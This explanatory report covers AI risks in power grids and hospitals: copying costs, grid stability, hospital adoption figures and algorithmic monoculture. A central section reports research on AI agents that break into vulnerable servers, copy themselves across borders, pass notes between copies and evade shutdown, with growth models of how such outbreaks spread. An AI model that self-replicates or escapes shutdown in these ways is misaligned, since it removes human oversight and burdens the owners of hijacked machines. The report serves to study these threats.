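# Risks from cheaply copied AI systems and from AI in power grids and hospitals

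## How AI software is copied, and where it is used in grids and hospitals

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today consist of a trained model with ordinary software around it. The model is a file that can be copied in minutes and run on thousands of machines at once, so a fault or a harmful aim built into it can be present wherever it runs. Electricity companies and hospitals now use such software in work where a wrong output has physical consequences, such as a blackout or a late diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is. Some worry most about AI systems that spread beyond anybody's control. Others expect ordinary errors repeated across many sites to cause harm sooner, and a third group thinks that scarce hardware, competent defenders and human operators will contain both risks.

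### Weights, inference and copies

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough for the purpose. Anyone with the file of weights and some freely available software to load it can run the model. Running it is called inference. The computer takes an input (a patient's chart, a weather forecast, a typed question), performs the arithmetic that the weights specify, and returns an output. A copy, or instance, is one running example of the model. Two copies may answer the same question in different words, because a language model's wording is usually partly random, but they have the same weights and so the same strengths and defects.

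Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. If they find a fault, they can replace the model for every customer at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot recall the files after release.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, gives figures for working out what it costs to copy and run a model. The largest open-weight model in the paper, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights in a file of about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. At eight bits per byte, the file is 952 gigabits, so a link that carries one gigabit per second moves it in 952 seconds, just under 16 minutes. A link ten times faster takes about a minute and a half,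 and a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about two hours and forty minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but an extra copy costs next to nothing on any of these links.

Running the model costs more, mainly because of memory. To run at a useful speed, the model needs all its weights in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The Nvidia H100s in the Palisade work hold 80 gigabytes each, so a 119-gigabyte file needs two. Renting two cost 5 to 8 dollars an hour in May 2026, so one such server running continuously would cost 120 to 190 dollars a day, or about 44,000 to 70,000 dollars a year. A thousand servers would need 2,000 H100s, which someone would have to rent for 5,000 to 8,000 dollars an hour or take from their owners.

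Two things weaken this limit. One server can handle many conversations at once, so the number of tasks in progress can far exceed the number of machines. Models of a given ability are also getting smaller. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, on a single older A100 chip at 1 to 2 dollars an hour. They note that a model of that size is within reach of high-end consumer graphics cards, but concede that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs.

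These figures are all for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand or scores a patient's risk of readmission is usually far smaller and can run on ordinary processors. So for much of the AI now used in grids and hospitals, the price of computing hardly limits the number of copies.

### Three kinds of copying

Owners make most copies of AI systems. For example, a company that sells hospital records software installs the same risk score at hundreds of hospitals, or an AI developer starts more servers when it gains customers. The owner knows roughly where the copies are and can correct or withdraw them. The danger is that the owner may ship a fault to every customer before anyone notices it.

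People can also copy AI systems without permission. An employee or intruder might steal a company's weights, or a criminal might install a model on someone else's machines. Downloading an open-weight model is lawful, so in that case only the unauthorized installation is a crime. The owner of the weights or machines has lost control, but a person still decides where each copy goes, and the copying stops when that person stops.

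An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. This requires an agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps. Air and colleagues report that agents self-replicated in experiments on machines prepared with known weaknesses. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, much longer than the transfer alone, because the agent also had to get into the machine, install software and start the model.

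A person can also start the self-replication. Air and colleagues distinguish self-spreading agents that people release deliberately, which they call AI worms, from rogue agents that replicate on their own initiative. Because the copying is the same in both cases and only the motive differs, the paper treats a system's ability and its inclination as separate questions, and its experiments measure only ability. Someone who releases an open-weight agent already has the file, whereas a rogue copy of a leading commercial model would have to get its own weights off the developer's machines, or recreate them, and then find hardware large enough to run them.

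Evidence about one kind of copying does not apply to another. For example, a vendor's ability to update software at a thousand hospitals overnight is not evidence that a model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

### How a grid stays in balance

An electricity grid connects generators to customers through high-voltage transmission lines and lower-voltage distribution lines. The wires store almost no energy, so at every moment generators and batteries must supply what customers are drawing, plus what the lines lose as heat.

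A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and the large generators on a grid spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. When the turbines deliver more power than customers draw, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

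A standard approximation shows how fast this goes. Just after a sudden loss of supply, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the capacity of the generators still running, and H is the inertia constant: the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could deliver full output from their stored motion alone. Take a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds that suddenly runs 5% short, which is a severe loss. The frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz per second. Grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically at 49 hertz, and this one would get there in roughly three seconds if nothing else responded. No control room can act in that time. Automatic governors on the turbines, and increasingly batteries, raise their output within seconds, and human operators then spend minutes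 restoring the reserves.

Protective devices act even faster. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator and opens a circuit breaker when the readings pass a set limit, often within about a tenth of a second. This protects the equipment, but when a line is disconnected, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If those overload and disconnect as well, the outage spreads in what is called a cascading failure. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines grid stability as the ability to hold voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes, such as the loss of a large generator, and names cascading failures and widespread blackouts as the result of losing that stability.

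Grid operators guard against cascades by following the N-1 rule, which requires that if any one line, transformer or generator fails, everything else stays within its limits. After a loss, they rearrange the power flows until the grid meets the rule again. The rule does not guarantee this in a common-cause failure, when many elements fail together for a shared reason.

### From forecasting to automatic control

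Much of the automation just described is decades old and follows fixed rules. It belongs to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and pumps. AI adds models that have learned their behaviour from data. How much a mistake matters depends a good deal on what the model is allowed to do.

The most detailed catalogue of such uses comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a planning guide for utilities, rate each use by the consequences if the AI fails and by the maturity of the technology. "Ready now" means that commercial products are already in wide use across the industry, "emerging" means pilots or early deployment, and "future state" means research, typically three to five years or more from wide adoption. Here is a selection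 from their catalogue, arranged by how much the software decides:

| Authority | Example | Consequence if it fails | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Demand, weather, wind and solar output | Moderate | Ready now |
| Advice to staff | Assigning repair crews during outages | Moderate | Emerging |
| Advice to staff | Detecting wildfires and predicting their risk | High | Ready now |
| Automatic control of small devices | Adjusting customers' smart appliances at peak demand | Moderate | Ready now |
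| Automatic control of many energy sources | Dispatching solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers | High | Ready now |
| Autonomous control of the grid itself | Changing protection settings and rerouting power | Highest | Future state |

Forecasting is rated a moderate risk because forecasts are made hours or a day ahead and pass through several human reviews. Jones and colleagues expect most errors to cost money, as when the operator schedules the wrong power stations or buys expensive power at the last minute. Autonomous control is at the high end of the scale because the software would act within milliseconds or seconds, too fast for anyone to check a decision before it took effect.

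In between, a system's authority doesn't always match the harm its errors can cause. A wildfire detector only raises an alarm, yet a missed fire can kill people, and a false alarm can lead a utility to cut power to thousands of homes, including those of medically vulnerable people. Advice can be as dangerous as control when the person receiving it has little time and no better information.

The table also shows that automatic control has already arrived at the edges of the grid, where software now on the market dispatches rooftop panels, home batteries and car chargers. One platform may direct thousands of devices, and Jones and colleagues warn that its errors could cascade across several feeders, the lines that serve neighbourhoods. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants, which combine many small devices under common software, could meet 10 to 20% of US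 peak demand by 2030.

Control rooms have been much slower to adopt AI. In an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators, cited by CSIS, 70% used AI for asset management and planning and 54% for developing the grid, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. Operators doubted whether they should rely on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Idaho rating of forecasting as "ready now", which implies wide use across the industry. CSIS is more cautious, saying that even the most mature AI applications for the grid are not yet used at scale in the United States. The survey is the better guide to what operators do, but it has no separate category for automatic control, so the share of operators who let AI act by itself remains unknown.

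### AI in a hospital

A hospital has no single number, like a grid's frequency, that shows at once that something has gone wrong. Its electronic health record system brings together each patient's history, test results, medicines and notes, and is often tied to scheduling and billing. Much hospital AI reads from this system or writes to it.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. A typical system uses a patient's record to estimate their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the risk is high. Other systems predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Clinicians decide what to do, but the scores influence which patients they look at first.

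AI-enabled medical devices are products containing machine learning that a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has authorised for medical use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most of these devices serve radiology, cardiology and neurology, and most reached the market because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA's list held about 1,450 devices in June 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives a total of 1,614 in September. Both figures count products authorised since 1995 and do not show how many hospitals use them.

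Note-writing tools and chatbots use generative AI, which produces new text. Note-writing tools record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note from it. Chatbots answer questions from staff, and some developers are building them for patients. The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, no device on the FDA's list used generative AI. The FDA is taking public comments until October 19, 2026, on how to regulate devices that do.

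Hospitals can still use a good deal of AI that the FDA has never reviewed, so the number of authorised devices is a poor measure of how much AI a hospital runs. The Congressional Research Service explains that US law does not count software for hospital administration or for keeping electronic patient records as a device. The law also excludes some clinical decision support software, provided, among other conditions, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

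Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system used predictive AI connected to their records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the surveyed hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for those that did not. Use was much more common in hospitals belonging to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%).

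About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their conditions would develop. Use grew fastest in office work, rising in a year from 36% to 61% of these hospitals for billing and from 51% to 67% for scheduling. Fewer used it to recommend treatments. The share was 53% among hospitals with AI from their records vendor and 16% among those that relied only on other sources.

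Hospitals get predictive AI mainly from the company that supplies their records system. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it this way. Since 71% of the hospitals in the study used predictive AI, about 57% of all hospitals in the study ran models from their records vendor. Among the market-leading vendor's customers, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% among customers of all other vendors. Hospitals that share a vendor may run different models, or different versions of the same model, but many evidently choose from the same set of products.

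Generative AI started later and spread quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of the 2,174 hospitals surveyed used it in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. If those plans held, more than half had it by the end of 2025. Hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning for generative AI than to be using it already, which suggests that some early adopters were less careful. A later paper states its finding in its title, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

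Individual doctors have adopted AI at least as fast. The American Medical Association (AMA) polled nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 81% used AI professionally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. They had an average of 2.3 uses for it, up from 1.1 in 2023. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These figures count doctors rather than hospitals, so they would include a doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone but whose hospital has never bought one.

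## The view that cheap copying makes AI harm different in scale

Some researchers think self-replication changes how much harm an AI system could do. Ordinarily, a faulty or hostile system can do damage only until someone stops it. If it can copy itself onto new machines, the damage depends on how many machines the copies occupy and how long any of them keep running.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much to develop this view. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) define "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a set of abilities that work together. A system with these abilities can earn money, through freelance work or crime, and spend it on computing power. It can also install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a plan is failing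 and try another. They worry most that nobody could then put a reliable upper limit on the harm, because an evaluator would have to consider what a model might do with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies", some of which might be training better successors.

The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left that out because someone might already have leaked or stolen the weights. The choice matters more now that capable open-weight models exist.

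In November 2024, METR followed this with its rogue replication threat model. According to Air and colleagues, METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, call self-replication an essential step in METR's account because it is how one AI becomes many.

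Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, told The Guardian that the world is fast approaching a time when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In *Yapay zeka kendini korumak için ne kadar ileri gidebilir?*, an article from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, he compares an AI that spreads itself over the internet to a new invasive species.

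### Why copies might matter more than one system

The economic part of the argument is older than today's language models. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagined software emulations of human brains. An employer could train one good worker and then make as many copies as the available hardware could run, so wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) applied the same idea to population. Human populations grow slowly because children take so long to raise, but copied minds start as adults, so their population can grow as fast as someone supplies machines.

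Language models already fit the copying part of this description. But in Hanson's scenario, the copies have owners who buy the hardware because the copies earn more than they cost. A rogue agent has no such owner, so it would have to earn the money for hardware or steal the machines, and the older argument does not explain how it would do either.

If many copies of an AI system are running, they can work in parallel, which makes the most difference for harms that divide into many separate jobs. Kinniment and colleagues give ransomware, blackmail, manipulation and paying people to commit crimes as examples of fairly crude threats that could become serious at scale. Each copy can write to a different victim. Parallel work helps less where the obstacle is knowledge. If a model lacks knowledge of the protection settings at a particular substation, running more copies won't supply it, though the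 copies can look for substations that are easier to attack.

The number of copies can also be a poor measure of how much work they do. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes cost about 55 dollars each and together produced 0.39 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. That is roughly a thousand words an hour.

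The Anthropic researchers also estimated what a very large network of such devices could support, using as their model a real botnet called Kimwolf (a botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control). Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives their estimate as about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100 chips. A company can rent that many chips for a few hundred dollars an hour or less. A criminal could use the network in other ways, such as sending scams from 133,000 places, but it would not be equivalent to 133,000 fast, tireless experts.

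Another claimed advantage is that what one copy learns can pass to the others. A person who discovers a better method has to teach it, whereas a copy can transfer a file of notes or even a new set of weights. As some evidence for this, Centrum.cz reports that when a model with nine billion weights passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Sharing a discovery among all existing copies requires a central channel that defenders could trace or block, though passing notes from parent to child does not.

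A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but no single company or government could shut down copies on machines in many countries. In one Palisade run, an agent copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade's researchers say that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between neighbouring machines, while anyone trying to shut it down would face a jurisdictional nightmare.

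This step depends on each copy carrying everything it needs. If an agent instead uses a commercial model over the internet, the provider can stop it by closing the account. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an intermediate case, in which agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such a file is more than two million times smaller than the weights of Palisade's largest model, so moving it takes almost no time. The agent still depends on whoever hosts the model, but much less so if it can use an open-weight model that many companies host.

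### The growth arithmetic

The claim that numbers could grow faster than people respond can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose every copy makes one attempt per round to set up another, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and nobody removes any copies. On average, N copies then produce s × N new ones. The total multiplies by 1 + s in each round, so after n rounds a single copy has become

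(1 + s)ⁿ

In Palisade's experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the highest success rate was 81%. If every copy tries to replicate once every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, one copy becomes about 13,300 after 16 rounds, or 12 hours (1.81¹⁶). Palisade's public simulator gives nearly the same answer, 13,000. The Decoder reports that Palisade built the simulator from the measured times and success rates, assuming an unlimited supply of targets, and that the researchers call the result an upper limit.

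This number depends heavily on how long each round takes. The same formula gives about 1,200 copies after twelve hours if a round takes an hour, and 1.5 million if it takes half an hour. Both round lengths are within the measured range.

The success rate is a bigger problem. The 81% is how often Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded in installing a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because it has no access to its own weights. The formula assumes that every copy is as good at replicating as its parent, but these copies would be Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of the attempts it did not refuse. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen at 81% and the Qwen copies replicated at 19%, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours, which is still an outbreak but one that a security team could deal with by hand.

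Here is how the result changes with the success rate, for 45-minute rounds:

| Success rate per round | Time to double | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 53 minutes | 13,300 |
| 33% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 96 |
| 19% | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% | About 9 hours | Fewer than 3 |

The 33% is the best rate for a model that copied its own weights. The 6% comes from a version of the test in which the agent also had to start its copy on the next attack, as the formula requires.

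Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to succeed at every stage, so s would be the product of its chances at each one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and then replicated in 88% of cases using ready-made tools. The product is about 37%. A real agent would also have to find a suitable machine. Air and colleagues gave their agent the target's address, and they think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck.

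If an agent finds such a server in only one round out of ten, the success rate per round falls from 81% to 8.1%, and after twelve hours there are three or four copies instead of 13,300. At that rate, the formula still gives more than a million copies in less than six days. People who fear replication are right to insist that a low success rate delays exponential growth without ending it. Growth ends when machines run short or someone removes copies.

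### When growth levels off or dies out

Let K be the number of machines that can run the model and that the agent can break into. When N of them already hold a copy, only a share 1 − N/K of the agent's attempts reach a free machine. Let r be the share of running copies that defenders remove in each round. The change in N per round is then

s × N × (1 − N/K) − r × N

With 1,000 suitable machines, a success rate of 81% and no removals, there are about 310 copies after ten rounds. After sixteen rounds there are 998, and growth has effectively stopped. Without the limit on machines, the formula gives 13,300 copies after sixteen rounds.

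If defenders remove 40% of copies per round, growth stops when new copies just replace the lost ones, which happens at K × (1 − r/s), or about 506 of the 1,000 machines. If they remove 81% or more, the population dies out. For the population to persist, each copy must produce, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections. Persistence therefore depends on how long copies last as well as how fast they replicate, so a slow replicator can persist and a fast one can die out.

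Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is 320 rounds of 45 minutes. If copies lasted that long on average, defenders would remove only about 0.3% of them per round, and even a 1% success rate would be enough for growth. The main limit would then be the supply of machines. It is doubtful that copies would last that long, though, because ordinary intruders try to stay quiet, while a large model needs a large file transfer and someone else's expensive processors.

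In the formula, a copy can also return to a machine that defenders have cleaned. If they fix the weakness too, K shrinks with every removal. Ordinary worms are vulnerable to this. Mirai, a botnet from 2016, could reach only the limited range of devices that were open to default passwords or its fixed set of prepared methods. An AI agent may be able to improvise. Palisade's agent got into three machines through three different weaknesses without knowing them in advance, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to work out unfamiliar devices by themselves. Fixing one weakness would then remove only some of the machines an agent could infect. This seems a better reason than speed to treat AI worms as something new, since The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that a network of cheap devices would grow more slowly than some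 conventional malware.

Defenders would probably remove copies faster as their numbers rose, because ten thousand copies attract more attention than ten, and that would hold the total down. Eliminating every copy is harder, because everywhere that copies can run, defenders have to keep removing them faster than new ones appear. If removal lags in one country or on one type of device, a population can survive there and spread again later. Clark describes something like this when he writes of agents that find "ecological niches" and live off other people's infrastructure, beyond human control. This version of the "no off switch" claim is more modest than Ladish's and easier to defend.

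### Replicators that double in days

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. Setting up inference on such weak hardware took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150, according to Centrum.cz. At a doubling time of three days, one copy would become 13,300 in about 41 days. Security companies would have weeks to notice the spread and publish fixes.

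The slow replicator gives experts more time, but they may still be unable to stop it. To shrink a population that would otherwise double every three days, defenders have to clean the average device within roughly four days. Much of that work would fall to people who don't know that anything is wrong, since few people check their television box for intruders even once a year. The owner of a GPU server is more likely to notice an intruder, because they have a bill to look at and usually have staff.

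If setup takes 51 hours and every other step is instant and always works, passing on notes would cut the doubling time from about four days to two or three by raising the success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

The weakest part of this scenario is the replicator. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from end to end in simplified tests. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, as Tom's Hardware points out. It ran on a separate server while it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on simulated Android devices that had deliberately been left open. As with Opus and Qwen, a strong model was installing a weak one. Whoever controls the separate server can stop the outbreak from growing by switching the server off, unless the small copies can keep spreading without help, and none of the small models in the tests could.

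Zhou and Freeman respond that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after. Matching GLM-5.2 by then is plausible, given how quickly small models have improved, but small replicators are less certain because real devices vary more than simulated ones and many have better protection. Similarly, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the possibility is reasonable to consider, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

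In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the Anthropic researchers do not claim to know what form replication will take. They mention a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres, and a model that tricks people into giving it computing credits. They advise making systems harder to break into and preparing for replicators that never entirely go away.

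## The view that ordinary faults repeated across many sites are the nearer danger

Some researchers and safety bodies worry less about AI that spreads itself than about flawed AI that institutions install at many sites. A rogue agent has to break into every machine it uses, whereas hospitals buy and install software themselves. In their view, serious harm requires only a fault that testing missed, in a product that many institutions use, and enough time before anyone notices. The system doesn't need to have a harmful aim, escape its owner or have advanced abilities. Even a simple risk score could cause serious harm if it ranked the wrong patients highest.

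The US Department of Energy made a similar distinction in its 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure. It put unintentional failures in a separate category from attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the software supply chain. The distinction matters in practice because better security does little about unintentional failures, such as a demand forecast that fails in weather unlike anything in its training data.

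The patient-safety organisation ECRI publishes a list of health technology hazards each year. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbot misuse first for 2026 and hospitals' lack of preparation for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information, second. An attacker or a software fault could cause digital darkness, and chatbot misuse needs no attacker. *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* explains that ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which may not cause the most frequent or severe incidents.

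### What sharing a system changes

Sharing a system does not in itself make faults more common. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. If 100 hospitals each use a different model, about five will have a faulty one. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all have the fault and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of hospitals with a faulty model is five in both cases.

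Faults shared across sites cause more harm on average than independent faults when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose 100 battery sites each supply 50 megawatts to a grid whose reserves can replace 1,000 megawatts. If five sites fail, the reserves cover the 250 megawatts lost. If all 100 fail, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts and customers lose power. Hospitals that depend on each other have a similar threshold, because five hospitals in trouble can send patients to their neighbours but a hundred can't. But where each mistake harms one patient and affects nobody else, 100 faulty hospitals do 20 times as much harm as five, so sharing a fault doesn't change the average harm.

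### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Researchers call it a monoculture when many organisations depend on the same model or software. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

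They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

The theorem is that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both relied on their staff. Independent rankings help the firm that hires second. If both firms use one ranking and it puts an excellent candidate at the bottom, both miss that person, whereas a second, independent ranking gives the candidate another chance.

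A small example shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. With accuracy settings of 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

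| This firm uses | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

The algorithm gives the higher number in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.19 each. They would have got 6.21 each if both had kept using their staff. The best candidate now goes unhired 12.4% of the time instead of 11.6%, even though the algorithm is better than the staff at spotting that candidate.

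The theorem's first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second therefore benefits from using an independent ranking. The other condition is that a firm does better when the competitor hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking, because that competitor leaves better candidates behind.

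The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other standard models of error do not. In one of them, the Plackett-Luce model, it makes no difference whether competitors share a ranking, so every firm should use the most accurate one. The trap also requires the algorithm's advantage to be small. In the example above, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm, and below it, at least one would do better to keep its staff.

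The losses in the published examples are small too. In Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper, sharing causes a loss of about 4% in an example with two firms, and lowers each firm's average from 0.552 to 0.551 in an example with three. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that firms that each choose selfishly still get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are.

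The proof compares the candidates hired in the best arrangement with those hired when each firm chooses for itself. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from candidates whom other firms have already hired by the time a firm's turn comes, the firms together already have at least half that value. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who are still available. Firms could get that value by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement, so if none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

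The limit assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. If the advice is systematically wrong, the guarantee weakens, and in extreme cases the loss has no limit. This exception matters for shared medical software, where people worry about scores that consistently rank one type of patient too low.

The theorem is weak evidence about hospital AI in general, because it is about organisations competing for the same candidates. Two hospitals with the same sepsis score are not doing that, and if one misses a case, the other gains and loses nothing. A closer medical parallel is the second opinion. A patient whom one hospital sends home may go to another, and if both use the same score, the second hospital is less likely to catch the first one's mistake. The theorem does show why variety may not come about by itself,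 since each buyer has good reason to choose the most accurate product even if everyone else has chosen it.

### When every system fails the same people

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the loss to the organisations making the decisions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the people on the receiving end. They also widen the definition of monoculture to include systems that differ but share components, such as training data. Their measure is

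share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

If two sepsis scores each miss 10% of cases independently, both will miss the same patient in 1% of cases. If the scores are identical, both will miss the same patient in 10% of cases. The ratio of shared misses to the number expected by chance is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Each score is equally accurate either way, so a hospital that tests only its own score cannot tell whether the two scores are independent or identical.

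Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data has this effect, using loan records and US census data. They trained several simple models either on the same records or on different records drawn at random from the same source. The error rates were almost identical, but models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the measurements were unstable because cases in which every model fails are rare. In the census data, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

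Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They had expected tools built on the same foundation model to fail together more often than tools built separately. With photographs of faces, the tools trained from scratch instead failed together most often, perhaps because they had all learned the quirks of one small dataset. With text, shared failures were most common when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top.

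Two hospital tools built on the same foundation model may not fail on the same patients. The case for expecting shared failures is stronger for the many hospitals that run models from their records vendor, provided they run the same version of the same model.

### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

A shared fault can put the same mistake in many places, and small mistakes can combine into a disaster. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how this happens. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001) recounts that four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the radioactive core melted.

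Perrow classifies systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers and operators don't foresee, for example because several parts depend on one component or because operators have only indirect information. It is tightly coupled if its processes can't be delayed, its steps have a fixed order and it has little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because its failure is easy to understand even if it can't be stopped.

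When a system has both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the way the system is built makes them inevitable, even though they are rare.

Power grids closely fit the description of tight coupling, since an imbalance or a lost line takes effect within seconds, though reserves provide some slack and one power station can often replace another. Grids also have much of the complexity Perrow describes, because a sudden loss in one region changes the frequency everywhere and operators must work out the cause from instruments.

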